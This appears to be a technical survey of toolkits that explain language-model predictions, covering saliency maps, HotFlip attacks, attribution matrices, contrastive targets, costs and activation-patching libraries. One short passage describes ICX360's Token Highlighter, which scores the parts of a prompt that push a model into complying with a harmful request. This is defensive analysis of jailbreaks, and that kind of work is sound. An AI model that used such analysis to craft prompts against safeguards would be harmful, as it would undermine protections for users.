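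With these two functions in place, the code for SmoothGrad doesn't have to be written for a particular model. It can repeatedly add noise and call `get_gradients()`, then average the results, so the same code works for a sentiment classifier and a coreference model.

However, a hook in the wrong place still returns numbers that look like gradients for the input. AllenNLP's *Changelog* describes such an error, which the developers fixed in November 2020. It affected transformer models that read pieces of words but return one vector per whole word. For these models, the toolkit measured gradients at the top of the transformer, after the model had combined the pieces, and the changelog says that the results were "not very informative".

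The vectors at the top of a transformer no longer stand for single words, because attention has carried information between positions in every layer. Take a tagger that reads the label for "Seattle" off the final vector at that position. The label's score doesn't depend directly on any other final vector, so its gradient is zero at every other position, however much the model relied on "went to" in the layers below. The resulting map would shade only "Seattle", and a user could easily conclude that the model ignores context. A fix to AllenNLP Interpret moved the gradient measurement to the embedding layer, below all of the attention, and combined the word pieces separately.

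The same release fixed two other faults in this code. The toolkit had used a rule of thumb to find the embedding layer of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and an update to the separate library that supplied the model had broken that rule. Hooks had also stayed attached to a model if an error interrupted a saliency method. A shared interface saves each user from fixing problems like these, but someone has to keep fixing them as the underlying models change. It also means that one misplaced hook makes every gradient method wrong for every model it affects.

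### A table for HotFlip to search

Besides the gradients, HotFlip needs an embedding for every candidate word. A model with fixed word vectors stores these in a table. Contextual embeddings, such as those from ELMo and the upper layers of BERT, vary from sentence to sentence, so no single vector can represent "bank". Computing each candidate's contextual embedding in the actual sentence would require running the model once per candidate, which HotFlip is designed to avoid.

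Wallace and colleagues solved this by using the last layer that processes each word without its context. In ELMo, this layer is a small network that turns a word's spelling into a list of numbers. The toolkit passes all the words from a task's training data through that network and saves the results as a substitute embedding table, which HotFlip then searches as it would any other.

Context still affects the estimate because the gradient passes back through all the contextual layers before the toolkit measures it. The table contains an embedding for each candidate that doesn't depend on context, and the gradient measures how the loss for this particular sentence would respond to a change at that position. BERT's lowest layer is an ordinary lookup in a table of word pieces, so the solution there is largely to use that table instead of the contextual output.

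AllenNLP's documentation describes the released version a little differently. The software reuses the model's own table if it can and builds a substitute, which the documentation calls a "fake embedding matrix", only for models that take characters as input or combine several kinds of embedding. It fills the substitute with words from the model's vocabulary, by default no more than 5,000, because a bigger table takes more time and memory. If a model's vocabulary contains only characters, there are no words to put in the table, so the attack may not work at all. When an attack fails, the right word may not have been among the 5,000, so the failure isn't evidence that the model is robust.

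The released attack also searches less thoroughly than the original HotFlip, which compares every possible swap at every position. AllenNLP's version first picks the token whose gradient has the largest L2 norm, then looks for the best replacement for that token. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, A, B and C, with embeddings (0, 1), (0, 0) and (3, 1). The text contains A and B, and the gradient of the loss is (0, 2) at A and (1, 0) at B. The toolkit starts with A because the gradient there is longer. But replacing A with B changes the estimated loss by −2 and replacing A with C changes it by 0, whereas replacing B with C would raise it by 3. The toolkit never changes a token twice, so it would get to B on the next step, after a pointless edit to A. The attack may therefore change more tokens than necessary to flip a prediction.

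### What the toolkit covered and how much work it took to extend

At launch, the toolkit's three saliency methods and two attacks worked on six tasks: reading comprehension, filling in masked words, text classification, textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), named-entity recognition and coreference. The models ranged from LSTM-based classifiers to BERT and RoBERTa. In April 2021 the developers added influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction.

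Wallace and colleagues intended their demonstrations to show that this breadth is useful. A reading-comprehension model relied on words shared by the question and the passage. An entailment model predicted a contradiction when the second sentence contained the word "politics", and a sentiment classifier wrongly chose the positive label because of the phrase "tony hawk style". These are believable faults that a developer would want to know about. However, Wallace and colleagues chose the examples themselves, and they don't report how many predictions they examined before finding them or whether anyone later fixed the models.

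Wallace and colleagues say they chose gradient methods because these work on any differentiable model, which includes practically all neural networks. LIME would have been more flexible, because it needs no gradients. Speed is a better argument for gradients, because LIME runs the model about a thousand times and people using an interactive web page won't wait that long.

The toolkit also included the web page. Wallace and colleagues built reusable components into AllenNLP's existing demonstration site to display saliency maps and attacks, so a developer could show a new model's results with one line of HTML. The table gives their figures for the work each kind of extension requires.

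| Addition | Code for the explanation | Code for the web demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, when the plain gradient method already exists | about 10 lines | about 5 lines, plus a one-line call to the display |
| A new model for a task already in the demonstrations | none | 1 changed line |
| A classifier for a task not yet in the demonstrations | 3 lines | 5 to 10 lines, plus a page copied from templates |

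These figures make a good case for the design, but they describe favorable examples. Most of the code that SmoothGrad needs already existed in the plain gradient method. Three lines are enough for a classifier because the function only has to attach a label to a text. For a tagger, it also has to find where each name begins and ends and copy the sentence for each name. The counts also come from the toolkit's developers. Someone new to AllenNLP would first have to learn how its models, Predictors and data readers fit together, which could easily take longer than writing ten lines. Wallace and colleagues didn't time anyone doing this, but they did publish tutorials for both kinds of extension.

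The tools for text at the time were much narrower. Wallace and colleagues mention three from 2018 and 2019 that display attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each position draws on the others, for particular kinds of model. One, Seq2Seq-Vis, was a visual debugger for models that turn one sequence into another, such as translation systems. Another tool of the period, QADiver, ran attacks only on question-answering models. Attention weights are less widely available than gradients because only models that use attention have them. Their arrangement also varies between designs, so a display made for one model is hard to reuse for another.

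General toolkits were already more common in computer vision, probably in part because most of the obstacles in this section rarely arise with images. An image is a grid of numbers before it enters the model, so a toolkit can compute the gradient with respect to the input without finding an embedding layer. An attack can make a pixel slightly brighter, so it doesn't need a table of possible replacements. Many vision models also return a single class.

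A specialized tool can offer explanations that only make sense for one kind of model. For example, a debugger for translation models can show how the model builds its output word by word, which has no counterpart in a sentiment classifier. AllenNLP Interpret only offered explanations that made sense for all of its tasks, so a specialized tool might well have been more useful to a team working on one kind of model.

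### From a token's gradient to its shading

Wallace and colleagues write that all three of their saliency methods use the L2 norm to reduce a token's gradient to a score. AllenNLP's documentation describes the plain gradient method as returning gradients that are "normalized and sanitized", but gives no formula. An L2 norm would fit that description, but so would the absolute value of the dot product of gradient and embedding, which can rank the tokens differently. The documentation does give the L2 norm as HotFlip's rule for choosing which token to replace. Readers can check what a dark token means in their own maps in the source code of their installed version.

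"Normalized" presumably means that the toolkit rescales the scores within each text, for example so that they add up to 1. Two tokens with raw scores of 2 and 1 would then get 0.67 and 0.33, and so would two tokens with raw scores of 0.002 and 0.001. Raw scores do differ this much between texts, because the toolkit uses the loss for the model's own prediction, and that loss becomes flatter as the model becomes more confident. When a classifier gives its chosen label a probability of 60%, the loss changes with that label's logit at a rate of −0.4. At 99.9%, the rate is −0.001. After rescaling, a prediction that slight changes could overturn may produce the same map as one that they would barely affect. The map still shows which words in a text matter most, but a user can't compare a word's shading across two texts.

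Other toolkits reduce gradients differently. Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, returns the absolute value of each number in the gradient by default. ferret, a toolkit for text models, multiplies the gradient by the input by default. For the token with embedding (1, 1) and gradient (0.5, −1), which scored about 1.12 by the L2 norm and −0.5 by the dot product, Captum's default returns 0.5 and 1, and the user still has to combine them. All of these methods have names like "gradient" or "saliency". for-sight-ai's *Saliency*, a documentation page for the more recent toolkit Interpreto, mentions a norm only as one example of how to turn the vector into a score. A researcher who switches toolkits but keeps the same method name may get different maps for the same model and text.

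### What "any model" meant

Wallace and colleagues say in their abstract that AllenNLP Interpret provides input gradients "for any AllenNLP model and task", which limits the claim to models built in AllenNLP. The toolkit worked across those models because they all returned a loss in the same way and embedded text through the same interface, as AllenNLP had already standardized both. Models built directly in PyTorch or in another library had neither guarantee. Their developers would have had to write much more than three lines of code to rebuild or wrap a model in AllenNLP's format before they could explain a single prediction.

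In December 2020, a year after the toolkit's publication, the developers relaxed this requirement by adding support for models from outside AllenNLP. The user writes a function, `get_interpretable_layer()`, that identifies the model's embedding layer. The other obstacles remain because the toolkit still works through a Predictor, which requires a model that can return a loss and a reader that turns text into instances. Users may also point to the wrong layer, a mistake that AllenNLP's developers had made with their own models until a month earlier.

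Even inside AllenNLP, a model was ready for explanation only if somebody had written `predictions_to_labeled_instances()` for its task. Wallace and colleagues are more cautious on the toolkit's project page, where they call the techniques "applicable to most models". An early edition of AllenNLP's documentation lists the function for classifiers, entailment, reading comprehension, taggers, coreference, and language models that fill in masked words or predict the next token. It doesn't list the function for parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, semantic role labeling, which works out who did what to whom, or sequence-to-sequence models, which write a whole output text.

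## How do toolkits explain text that a model generates?

AllenNLP Interpret's list of tasks did not include generating a whole text, such as a translation or a summary. Models that do this are harder to explain because a toolkit has to explain a separate prediction for every token and then condense those explanations into something a person can read.

### A matrix instead of a list

Toolkits explain a classifier's prediction with one score per input token. For generated text, they use an attribution matrix, in which the entry $A_{ij}$ is the importance of input $i$ for output token $j$. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) presents a toolkit built around such matrices. In one of its examples, a model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which wrongly turns "her" into "zijn" (his). In the column for "zijn", the English word "her" scores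 0.21 and "teacher" only 0.03. Two Dutch words that the model had already generated also score well, "verliest" (loses) at 0.18 and "leraar" (a male teacher) at 0.13. The model may have made the pronoun agree with the masculine noun it had already generated.

Sarti and colleagues compared this translation with one that uses the gender-neutral noun "leerkracht" and the correct pronoun "haar". The noun's score for the pronoun rose by 0.18, while the score of "her" fell by 0.10, so by this measure "her" mattered less when the pronoun was correct. The scores in the first matrix are all positive, as with the L2 norm, so they don't show whether "her" made the model more or less likely to produce the pronoun.

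Toolkits differ on whether they show how words the model has already generated influence the next one. Inseq lets the user include scores for these earlier words. In Captum's source code, the gradient methods compute these scores and then remove them from the result. Doing the same in the Dutch example would remove the score for "leraar", the best clue to the mistake.

### Adding up the columns

Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, give a smaller matrix of signed scores. Their prompt was "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include", and they used Captum to explain the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." They treated five parts of the prompt as features and estimated Shapley values by sampling. The table gives their scores, with two added columns of row sums calculated before rounding.

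| Feature | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 | 1.18 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 2.23 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 | 1.32 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 | 0.54 |

Captum's usual target is the logarithm of the probability, so a score of 1.08 corresponds to multiplying the probability of "golfing" by about three. "Palm Coast" is the main reason the model generated "golfing".

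Someone who wants to explain the whole continuation would get a different answer. The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is everything written before token $t$. The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, so a feature's score for a whole text is the total across the text's columns. If these three columns were the whole text, Palm Coast would score −0.07 and look irrelevant because its large effects on golfing and hiking cancel, and only "lawyer" would stand out. Adding absolute values instead puts Palm Coast first and "lawyer" fourth. Both summaries are correct, but a user who saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

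The columns also depend on each other. Captum holds the continuation fixed, so the scores for hiking measure each feature's effect on the probability of "hiking" after "playing golf". They don't show that the model associates Palm Coast with a dislike of hiking. Miglani and colleagues note that "Dave" and "His" score positively for golfing and negatively for cooking, which may reflect a gender bias. This interpretation also depends on the baseline, since each score compares a feature with its replacement, such as "Sarah" for "Dave" or a random draw from a list of common names.

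### Choosing what to compare the output with

Explaining a single token's logit is a poor way to answer many questions about generated text. For example, when a model continues "The manager went home because" with "he", some words in the prompt matter because they make a pronoun likely, and others because they favor "he" over "she", but the logit of "he" combines both effects.

A contrastive target is the logit of the token the model produced minus the logit of an alternative:

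$$z_{\text{he}} - z_{\text{she}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{he}}}{p_{\text{she}}}$$

The right-hand side holds because softmax divides both tokens' exponentiated logits by the same total, which cancels. Suppose "he" has a logit of 6 and "she" a logit of 4. Without "because", the logits are 2 and 0, and without "manager" they are 5 and 5. Leave-one-out on the logit of "he" gives "because" a score of 4 and "manager" a score of 1. On the contrastive target, "because" gets 2 − 2 = 0 and "manager" gets 2 − 0 = 2. The ranking flips since "because" raises both logits equally, while "manager" accounts for the whole gap between them.

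Inseq offers this target for logits and for probabilities. In an example from Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution*, a model translates "I said hi to the manager" into Italian, where "the" can be masculine ("il") or feminine ("la"). The masculine form is 70% more likely (presumably 70 percentage points, since the target is a difference in probability), and the word "manager" has the most influence on this difference. The same approach can help explain why a model gave a wrong answer instead of the right one.

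Sarti and colleagues tried contrastive targets on a larger scale with 49 Turkish occupations. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for he, she and it, and the translation model chose "she" for only 5 of the 49. The difference in probability between "she" and "he" correlated with the share of women in each occupation (a Kendall's τ of −0.44, where 0 means no relation and ±1 a perfect one). They take this as support for contrastive methods, but the correlation uses only the probabilities, not the attributions. Comparing the two pronouns was useful here, but the attributions added little, because the contrastive gradient scores for the occupation word, which ought to show the bias, had a correlation of about zero.

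A toolkit can also explain the likelihood of text that the model didn't write. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's toolkit for explaining language models, which includes a method called Token Highlighter. The method uses the likelihood of a stock opening such as "Sure, I'd like to help you with this" to look for the parts of a prompt that push a model into complying with a harmful request. In the paper's example, the prompt sets up a story about a warrior who trains recruits. The question about how to cause physical harm scored 0.190, against 0.152 and 0.136 for two scene-setting sentences. The order is sensible, although the gaps aren't large.

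### Tokens, words or sentences

Models often split words into pieces, and a score for half a word is hard to interpret. Sarti and colleagues give the example of "Explanation", which may become "Expl" and "anation". Getting a score for the whole word requires deciding how to combine the scores of its pieces.

Suppose one word consists of two tokens with scores of 0.5 and −0.1, and the next word is a single token with a score of 0.3. The first word has a mean of 0.2, which ranks it below the second, but a sum of 0.4, which ranks it above. The gap can be much bigger with sentences. A twenty-token sentence in which one token scores 2 and the rest score 0 has a mean of 0.1 and a sum of 2, while a four-token sentence in which every token scores 0.2 has a mean of 0.2 and a sum of 0.8. Averaging hides a decisive word in a long sentence, whereas summing favors long sentences but preserves completeness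 for methods such as integrated gradients.

Perturbation methods can avoid merging scores by removing the whole unit at once. This measures the combined effect of its parts, which can differ from the sum of their separate effects. In the toy review with the score min(1, total evidence), deleting "brilliant" or "moving" alone changes nothing, so the two word scores add up to 0, but deleting both as one phrase lowers the score by 1.

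Removing single tokens also tends to produce odd text. Miglani and colleagues note that replacing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast" would create a Florida city that doesn't exist, and the model's reaction might mean little. Captum therefore lets users define the units and group related ones, such as a city and its state. In another of their examples, the units were four sample reviews with labels, placed in a prompt before the review "I really liked the movie, it had a captivating plot!" All four samples lowered the model's confidence in "Positive", and the sample "I loved it, it was an amazing story!", itself labeled positive, lowered it the most, which would have been hard to see from a map of shaded tokens.

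### What the main libraries support

Captum's language-model classes wrap its general explanation methods so they accept text. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* lists five perturbation methods for generated text. Three return the full matrix, while LIME and Kernel SHAP return scores only for the whole output. The source code also includes three gradient methods. According to Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, version 0.9.0 no longer includes Captum Insights, the library's former visual interface.

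The SHAP library grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) report in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* that its default method for text, PartitionSHAP, groups neighboring tokens into clusters and gives every token in a cluster the same score. PartitionSHAP produces a separate set of scores for each output token. The researchers found no paper that describes the method and had to investigate the software to learn how it handles models that return only text.

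ferret builds its gradient methods on Captum but explains classifiers, not generators. Inseq also takes most of its methods from Captum and applies them to generators from Hugging Face's Transformers, the most common library of open models. Interpreto, which Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, released in December 2025 and have since revised, covers both tasks. ICX360 came out in November 2025. It explains a whole phrase or sentence of output at once, so it has no matrix to summarize.

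| Library | Models and tasks | Methods for scoring or changing the input | Result for generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | PyTorch models generally; text generators with a Hugging Face-style interface | For generators: ablation, exact and sampled Shapley values, LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, gradient times activation | Scores per output token and for the whole output |
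| SHAP | Classifiers and generators | PartitionSHAP by default for text | Scores per output token |
| ferret | Classifiers | Gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, among others | None |
| Inseq | Decoders and encoder-decoders that generate text | Gradient times input, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients (two versions), GradientSHAP, attention weights, occlusion, LIME | Matrix, with contrastive targets |
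| Interpreto | Classifiers and decoders | Occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Sobol; saliency, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP, SquareGrad, VarGrad | Scores for the output token the user selects |
| ICX360 | Generators, run locally or on a server | Variants of LIME and Shapley values, Token Highlighter, contrastive prompts (CELL) | One set of scores, or a changed prompt |

Occlusion here means replacing one unit at a time, as leave-one-out does. Interpreto's attribution methods don't cover encoder-decoder models such as T5, which people use for translation and summarization, so users of these models need Inseq or another library.

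Inseq has also added a command for tracing how context affects the generated text. It first looks for output tokens that depend on the context, then attributes each one to words in the context. In the example from Inseq's *v0.6.0* release notes, GPT-2 continues a passage with "to the hospital", and the command traces "hospital" back to "sick".

Poché and colleagues and Wei and colleagues each publish a table comparing toolkits, in which only their own has every feature. Poché and colleagues mark Captum and Inseq as lacking a choice between tokens, words and sentences. But Captum accepts phrases and sentences as units, and Inseq can merge tokens into words. The mark may mean only that neither toolkit has a single built-in setting for this choice. Wei and colleagues mark Captum as unable to explain a full generation, although they describe how it computes the log probability of the whole output.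 Such tables are a decent guide to what a toolkit's developers cared about, but not to what other toolkits can do.

### Interpreto's three stages and its defaults

Interpreto splits every attribution method into the same three stages. It makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and combines the results into one score per unit.

In LIME, the first stage hides random words and the last stage fits the linear model. In SmoothGrad, the first stage adds noise and the last stage averages the gradients. VarGrad differs from SmoothGrad only in the last stage, where it takes the variance of the gradients. A researcher with a new way of hiding words only has to write the first stage. The user supplies a model, its tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) and a text, and can name the class or output text to explain. Otherwise, Interpreto explains whatever the model predicts.

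The defaults settle several of the questions above without the user noticing:

- **Word level.** The user sees no word pieces and no special tokens. If a model relies heavily on the marker at the start of a text, the default map won't show it. For gradient methods, Interpreto scores the tokens first and then merges them, by default with a mean, which dilutes long words. For perturbation methods it hides whole words.
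- **Logits.** Poché and colleagues chose logits because softmax ties the classes together, so that one class can lose probability merely because another gains. The drawback appears in the example of "because": a word that raises every candidate equally still gets credit for the one that the model chose.
- **Gradient times input.** The user gets an estimate of what each word contributed, with a sign, compared with an embedding of zeros. Without the multiplication, the score would describe sensitivity to small changes.

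Interpreto's documentation is inconsistent about the last default. The *API* page, in a copy from January 2026, lists it as off, while the *integrated gradients* page and the paper list it as on. Users who need to know what their scores mean can avoid the ambiguity by setting the option explicitly.

### What an explanation costs

Poché and colleagues estimate that an attribution typically takes seconds and requires 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradient computations. A gradient computation includes a backward pass, so it takes roughly two to three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass alone. The range of 5 to 20 gradient computations is therefore equivalent to roughly 10 to 60 forward passes.

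As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per model parameter for each token. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 trillion operations to read a 1,000-token prompt. On hardware that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, that takes 0.16 seconds. The table uses these figures to estimate the computation required, assuming 750 words per 1,000 tokens and counting a gradient computation as three forward passes.

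| Method | 8 billion parameters, 1,000 tokens | 8 billion parameters, 10,000 tokens | 80 billion parameters, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 gradient computations | 10 seconds | 1.6 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 100 forward passes | 16 seconds | 2.7 minutes | 27 minutes |
| One forward pass per word | 2 minutes | 3.3 hours | 33 hours |

The computation each method needs grows in proportion to model size. With a fixed number of passes, it also grows roughly in proportion to prompt length. It grows much faster for methods that remove one word at a time, such as occlusion, because a prompt ten times as long needs ten times as many passes and each pass takes ten times as long. Interpreto's estimate of 100 forward passes is therefore realistic for occlusion on a paragraph, but not on a long report. For long prompts, computation would grow even faster than this, because attention compares every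 position with the others. More hardware would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

Gradient methods lose their usual speed advantage when the answer is long, because Captum runs them separately for each output token. At 20 gradient computations per token, a matrix for a hundred-token answer would take 2,000 computations, or about 16 minutes in the fastest case above. A perturbation method needs no extra passes for a longer answer, because one forward pass over the altered prompt and the fixed answer gives the probability of every token in the answer. Captum offers this as an option. By default it goes through the answer token by token, which is slower but reproduces the original generation more exactly.

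Scoring larger units of text reduces computation the most. Exact Shapley values take over a million forward passes for twenty words, but only 32 for Dave's five features. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this idea in MExGen, the method behind part of ICX360. MExGen scores sentences first, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words and scores again. For a text of fifty sentences with twenty words each, removing one word at a time takes 1,000 runs. Scoring the 50 sentences, then splitting three of them and scoring the resulting 107 units, takes 157. However, MExGen can miss two words with strong opposite effects if their sentence gets a low score and is never split.

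Memory can be a harder limit than time. The parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model take 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, and gradient methods also have to store activations for the backward pass. Inseq can load models at 8 bits per parameter, which halves the memory needed for the parameters. Sarti and colleagues saw little change in the attributions, though they describe their check as minimal.

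### When only the provider can run the model

Users of a closed model can't run gradient methods or attacks such as HotFlip, so they are left with perturbation methods. These methods need a numerical output to measure, but providers usually return text and only sometimes token probabilities.

If the provider returns probabilities, the number can be the log probability of the original answer under each altered prompt. The provider has to score an answer that the user supplies, and a list of the few most likely tokens may not include the original one after the prompt has changed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume access to the logits of the whole vocabulary for this reason or a similar one. Software can also be an obstacle. Captum's language-model classes call the model's own code, although its perturbation methods don't need the weights. In April 2025 a contributor proposed a Captum class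 for remote models that return log probabilities, but the current documentation lists no such class.

If the provider returns only text, the toolkit can compare the model's answers. MExGen removes part of the prompt, has the model generate a new answer and measures how similar it is to the original. In the leave-one-out version, the removed part's score is the drop in similarity. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns text into a number in this way. One scalarizer compares embeddings of the two answers, others use a second language model to rate how well one answer matches the other, and another estimates whether the original answer implies the new one.

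In tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, some of these scalarizers led to explanations close to those from log probabilities, which is encouraging for users of closed models. But the comparison requires a model whose probabilities are available, and the models they used had 306 million and 770 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial models. Depending on how it is computed, a similarity score may also rate two summaries as nearly identical when they differ only in the number of deaths. And a model that samples its words at random may give a different answer to an unchanged prompt, so a user should measure that variation first.

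Each altered prompt costs money to run. At 5 dollars per million input tokens, the 157 runs in the example above would cost at most about 1 dollar for a 1,300-token prompt, and 1,000 runs would cost about 6.50 dollars. This is affordable for one puzzling answer but not for every answer in a busy product.

CELL, another method in ICX360, also works with text alone. It searches for a small edit to the prompt that changes the answer in a chosen way. Wei and colleagues demonstrate it on the question "What is the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles?", which a model answered with "Airline". After ten calls, CELL had changed "way to" to "price to", and the answer became "$1,099". This edit changed the meaning of the question, so any competent model would have answered differently. A contrastive prompt is more informative when the edit shouldn't change the answer.

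A provider can also compute attributions and return them to users. For example, Tessl's documentation of the client software for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, describes importance scores for tokens or words. Users don't need the model's weights, but they can't check the calculation. The remaining option is to feed the closed model's answer to an open model and explain the probability that the open model assigns to it. These attributions describe the open model, and the closed model may have relied on quite different words.

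## How do toolkits give access to a model's internal computations?

Attributions relate a model's input words to its output words, but they don't show what the model computes in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behavior, have built separate toolkits for reading and changing those computations.

### Reading and changing activations

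For each position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every attention and feedforward block adds its result to this list. An attention block contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and can each use information from different positions.

A made-up model can show the basic operations. It keeps only two numbers per position. The first serves as the logit of "Paris" and the second as the logit of "Rome", the only two answers the model can give. Its input is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".

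The simplest operation is to record activations. A hook copies the residual stream at the last position. Its value is (1, 2) halfway through the model and (4, 1) after the last layer. The model answers "Paris" because the first number in the final vector is larger than the second.

The logit lens turns a recorded activation into word scores by skipping the remaining layers and going straight to the model's last step:

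$$\text{logits}^{(\ell)} = W_U \,\text{norm}\big(h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the table that converts final activations into logits, and norm is the rescaling applied just before that conversion. The made-up model has no rescaling, so halfway through, the lens gives "Rome" a score of 2 and "Paris" a score of 1. The model itself never applies the table at that point, and its later layers may use the activations for something other than choosing a word, so these scores don't establish that the model's prediction was first "Rome" and then changed.

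Steering adds a direction $v$ to an activation, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Adding (−2, 3) to the final activation gives (2, 4), and the model now answers "Rome". To find a useful direction in a real model, researchers often average the activations for two groups of texts, such as true and false statements, and subtract one average from the other.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of learned directions:

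$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, $f_i$ is how active that feature is (zero for most features), and $b$ is a constant. To learn what a feature stands for, a user can look at the texts that activate it most, or apply $W_U$ to its direction to see which words it promotes. Adding the direction to the residual stream steers the model with that feature.

Recording, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders only describe what a model computed. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) point out that such evidence is correlational until somebody intervenes. Steering and activation patching are two ways to intervene.

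### A patching example

Activation patching takes an activation from a model's run on one text, inserts it at the same place in a run on another text, and measures how the output changes. A competent model continues the well-known test sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and a researcher could use patching to find which attention heads are responsible.

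The researcher first needs a second text with the same number of tokens but a different expected answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" works because it changes the expected answer from "Mary" to "John". The score is a contrastive target, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The researcher runs the model on the changed text and saves each head's output at the last position, then runs it repeatedly on the original text, replacing one head's output with the saved one each time.

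| Run | Score | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.0 | |
| Changed text | −3.0 | |
| Original text, head A replaced | 2.1 | −30% |
| Original text, head B replaced | 3.3 | +10% |
| Original text, head C replaced | 3.0 | 0% |

Head A was making the model more likely to choose "Mary", since "Mary" becomes less likely without A's original output. Head B was making "Mary" less likely.

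Head C is harder to judge because it may have nothing to do with names, or another head may do the same job. Suppose heads C and D each supply enough evidence for "Mary" on their own, as "brilliant" and "moving" each did for a positive review. Replacing C alone would then change nothing. A researcher can also patch in the other direction, inserting C's original output into the run on the changed text, which in this case would raise the score. Replacement tests whether a part is necessary and insertion tests whether it is sufficient, so running both would reveal that C has a backup.

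### Rebuilding a model or wrapping it

These operations are simple once software has found the right activations, but finding them is difficult because developers write each model's code in their own way. In Hugging Face's code, the layers of GPT-2 are at `model.transformer.h`, while those of Llama, Meta's family of open models, are at `model.model.layers`, so a patching script written for one fails on the other.

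TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, loads the weights of GPT-2, Llama and other models into one general transformer implementation. Every activation has the same name across these models, so a researcher can change the model's name and keep the rest of the script.

The disadvantage was that somebody had to fit each new architecture into the general transformer, and any mistake would produce a slightly different model. Even a correct version could give slightly different numbers. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* documents this for Mixtral, in which each layer has several feedforward networks, called experts, and selects a few of them for each token. A tiny rounding difference can make a layer select a different expert, which makes the difference much larger. In half precision, the errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. An error of that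 size changes the odds between two words by about 0.2%, which matters little in most experiments, though individual errors can be larger.

The old TransformerLens also altered the weights on purpose by default. One change subtracted the average logit from every logit. For example, logits of 2 and 1 become 0.5 and −0.5, and softmax still gives about 73% and 27%. The difference between the logits also stays the same, but an attribution for a single logit may change. Such changes make some analyses cleaner, but a recorded number doesn't always match the corresponding number in the original model.

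NNsight wraps the model's original code instead. The user writes ordinary Python in a `model.trace(...)` block to read or change any internal value, and the library executes it while the model runs. This preserves the model's exact behavior and works for any PyTorch model. But the user has to know what the original developers named each part of the model and the format of its output.

TransformerLens has since switched to wrapping. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) calls adding models the biggest single pain point of the earlier versions and writes that requests for missing models kept growing. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, runs Hugging Face's own code behind an adapter that translates its names into TransformerLens's. The developers write one adapter per architecture instead of rebuilding the model, and tests compare the adapter's outputs with the original's. At release, version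 3.0 supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families for version 2.0. Support for some newer kinds of model is still rough, and version 3.0 doesn't yet have the earlier options for spreading a model over several processors.

The new version of TransformerLens keeps the raw weights, which the migration guide calls the biggest change in behavior. A researcher who only replaces the loading command may get activations that differ from the old version's, without an error message. A steering direction computed from the old activations might not fit the new ones. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing.

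NNsight has kept its approach, and the examples on its current package page still use each model's own names for its parts, such as `transformer.h` for GPT-2 and `model.layers` for Llama. Both libraries are now mostly designed to run the model's original code, but they differ in whether the library or the user has to handle the names in that code.

### When the original code changes

A wrapper depends on code that other people can change at any time. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes one such change in version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers. Before then, a layer of a Llama or Qwen model returned a tuple, a Python container that can hold several items, with the activations first, so researchers extracted them with `output[0]`. The new version returned the activations directly, as a tensor (a grid of numbers). Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

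The bugs were silent because `[0]` is valid for both. On a tuple, it selects the first item. On a tensor, it selects the first entry along the first dimension, which here is the first text in the batch, the group of texts that the model processes together. As an illustration, suppose a researcher steers a model on a batch of eight prompts, each 10 tokens long, with 4,096 numbers per token:

| | Layer returns a tuple | Layer returns a tensor |
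|---|---|---|
| What `output[0]` selects | All activations, 8 × 10 × 4,096 | The first prompt's activations, 10 × 4,096 |
| Prompts that `output[0][:] += v` steers | 8 | 1 |
| Average effect, if steering moves each prompt's score by 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

The same line of code runs without an error in both cases. In the second case, the researcher would conclude that steering has a weak effect, even though the code steered only one of the eight prompts.

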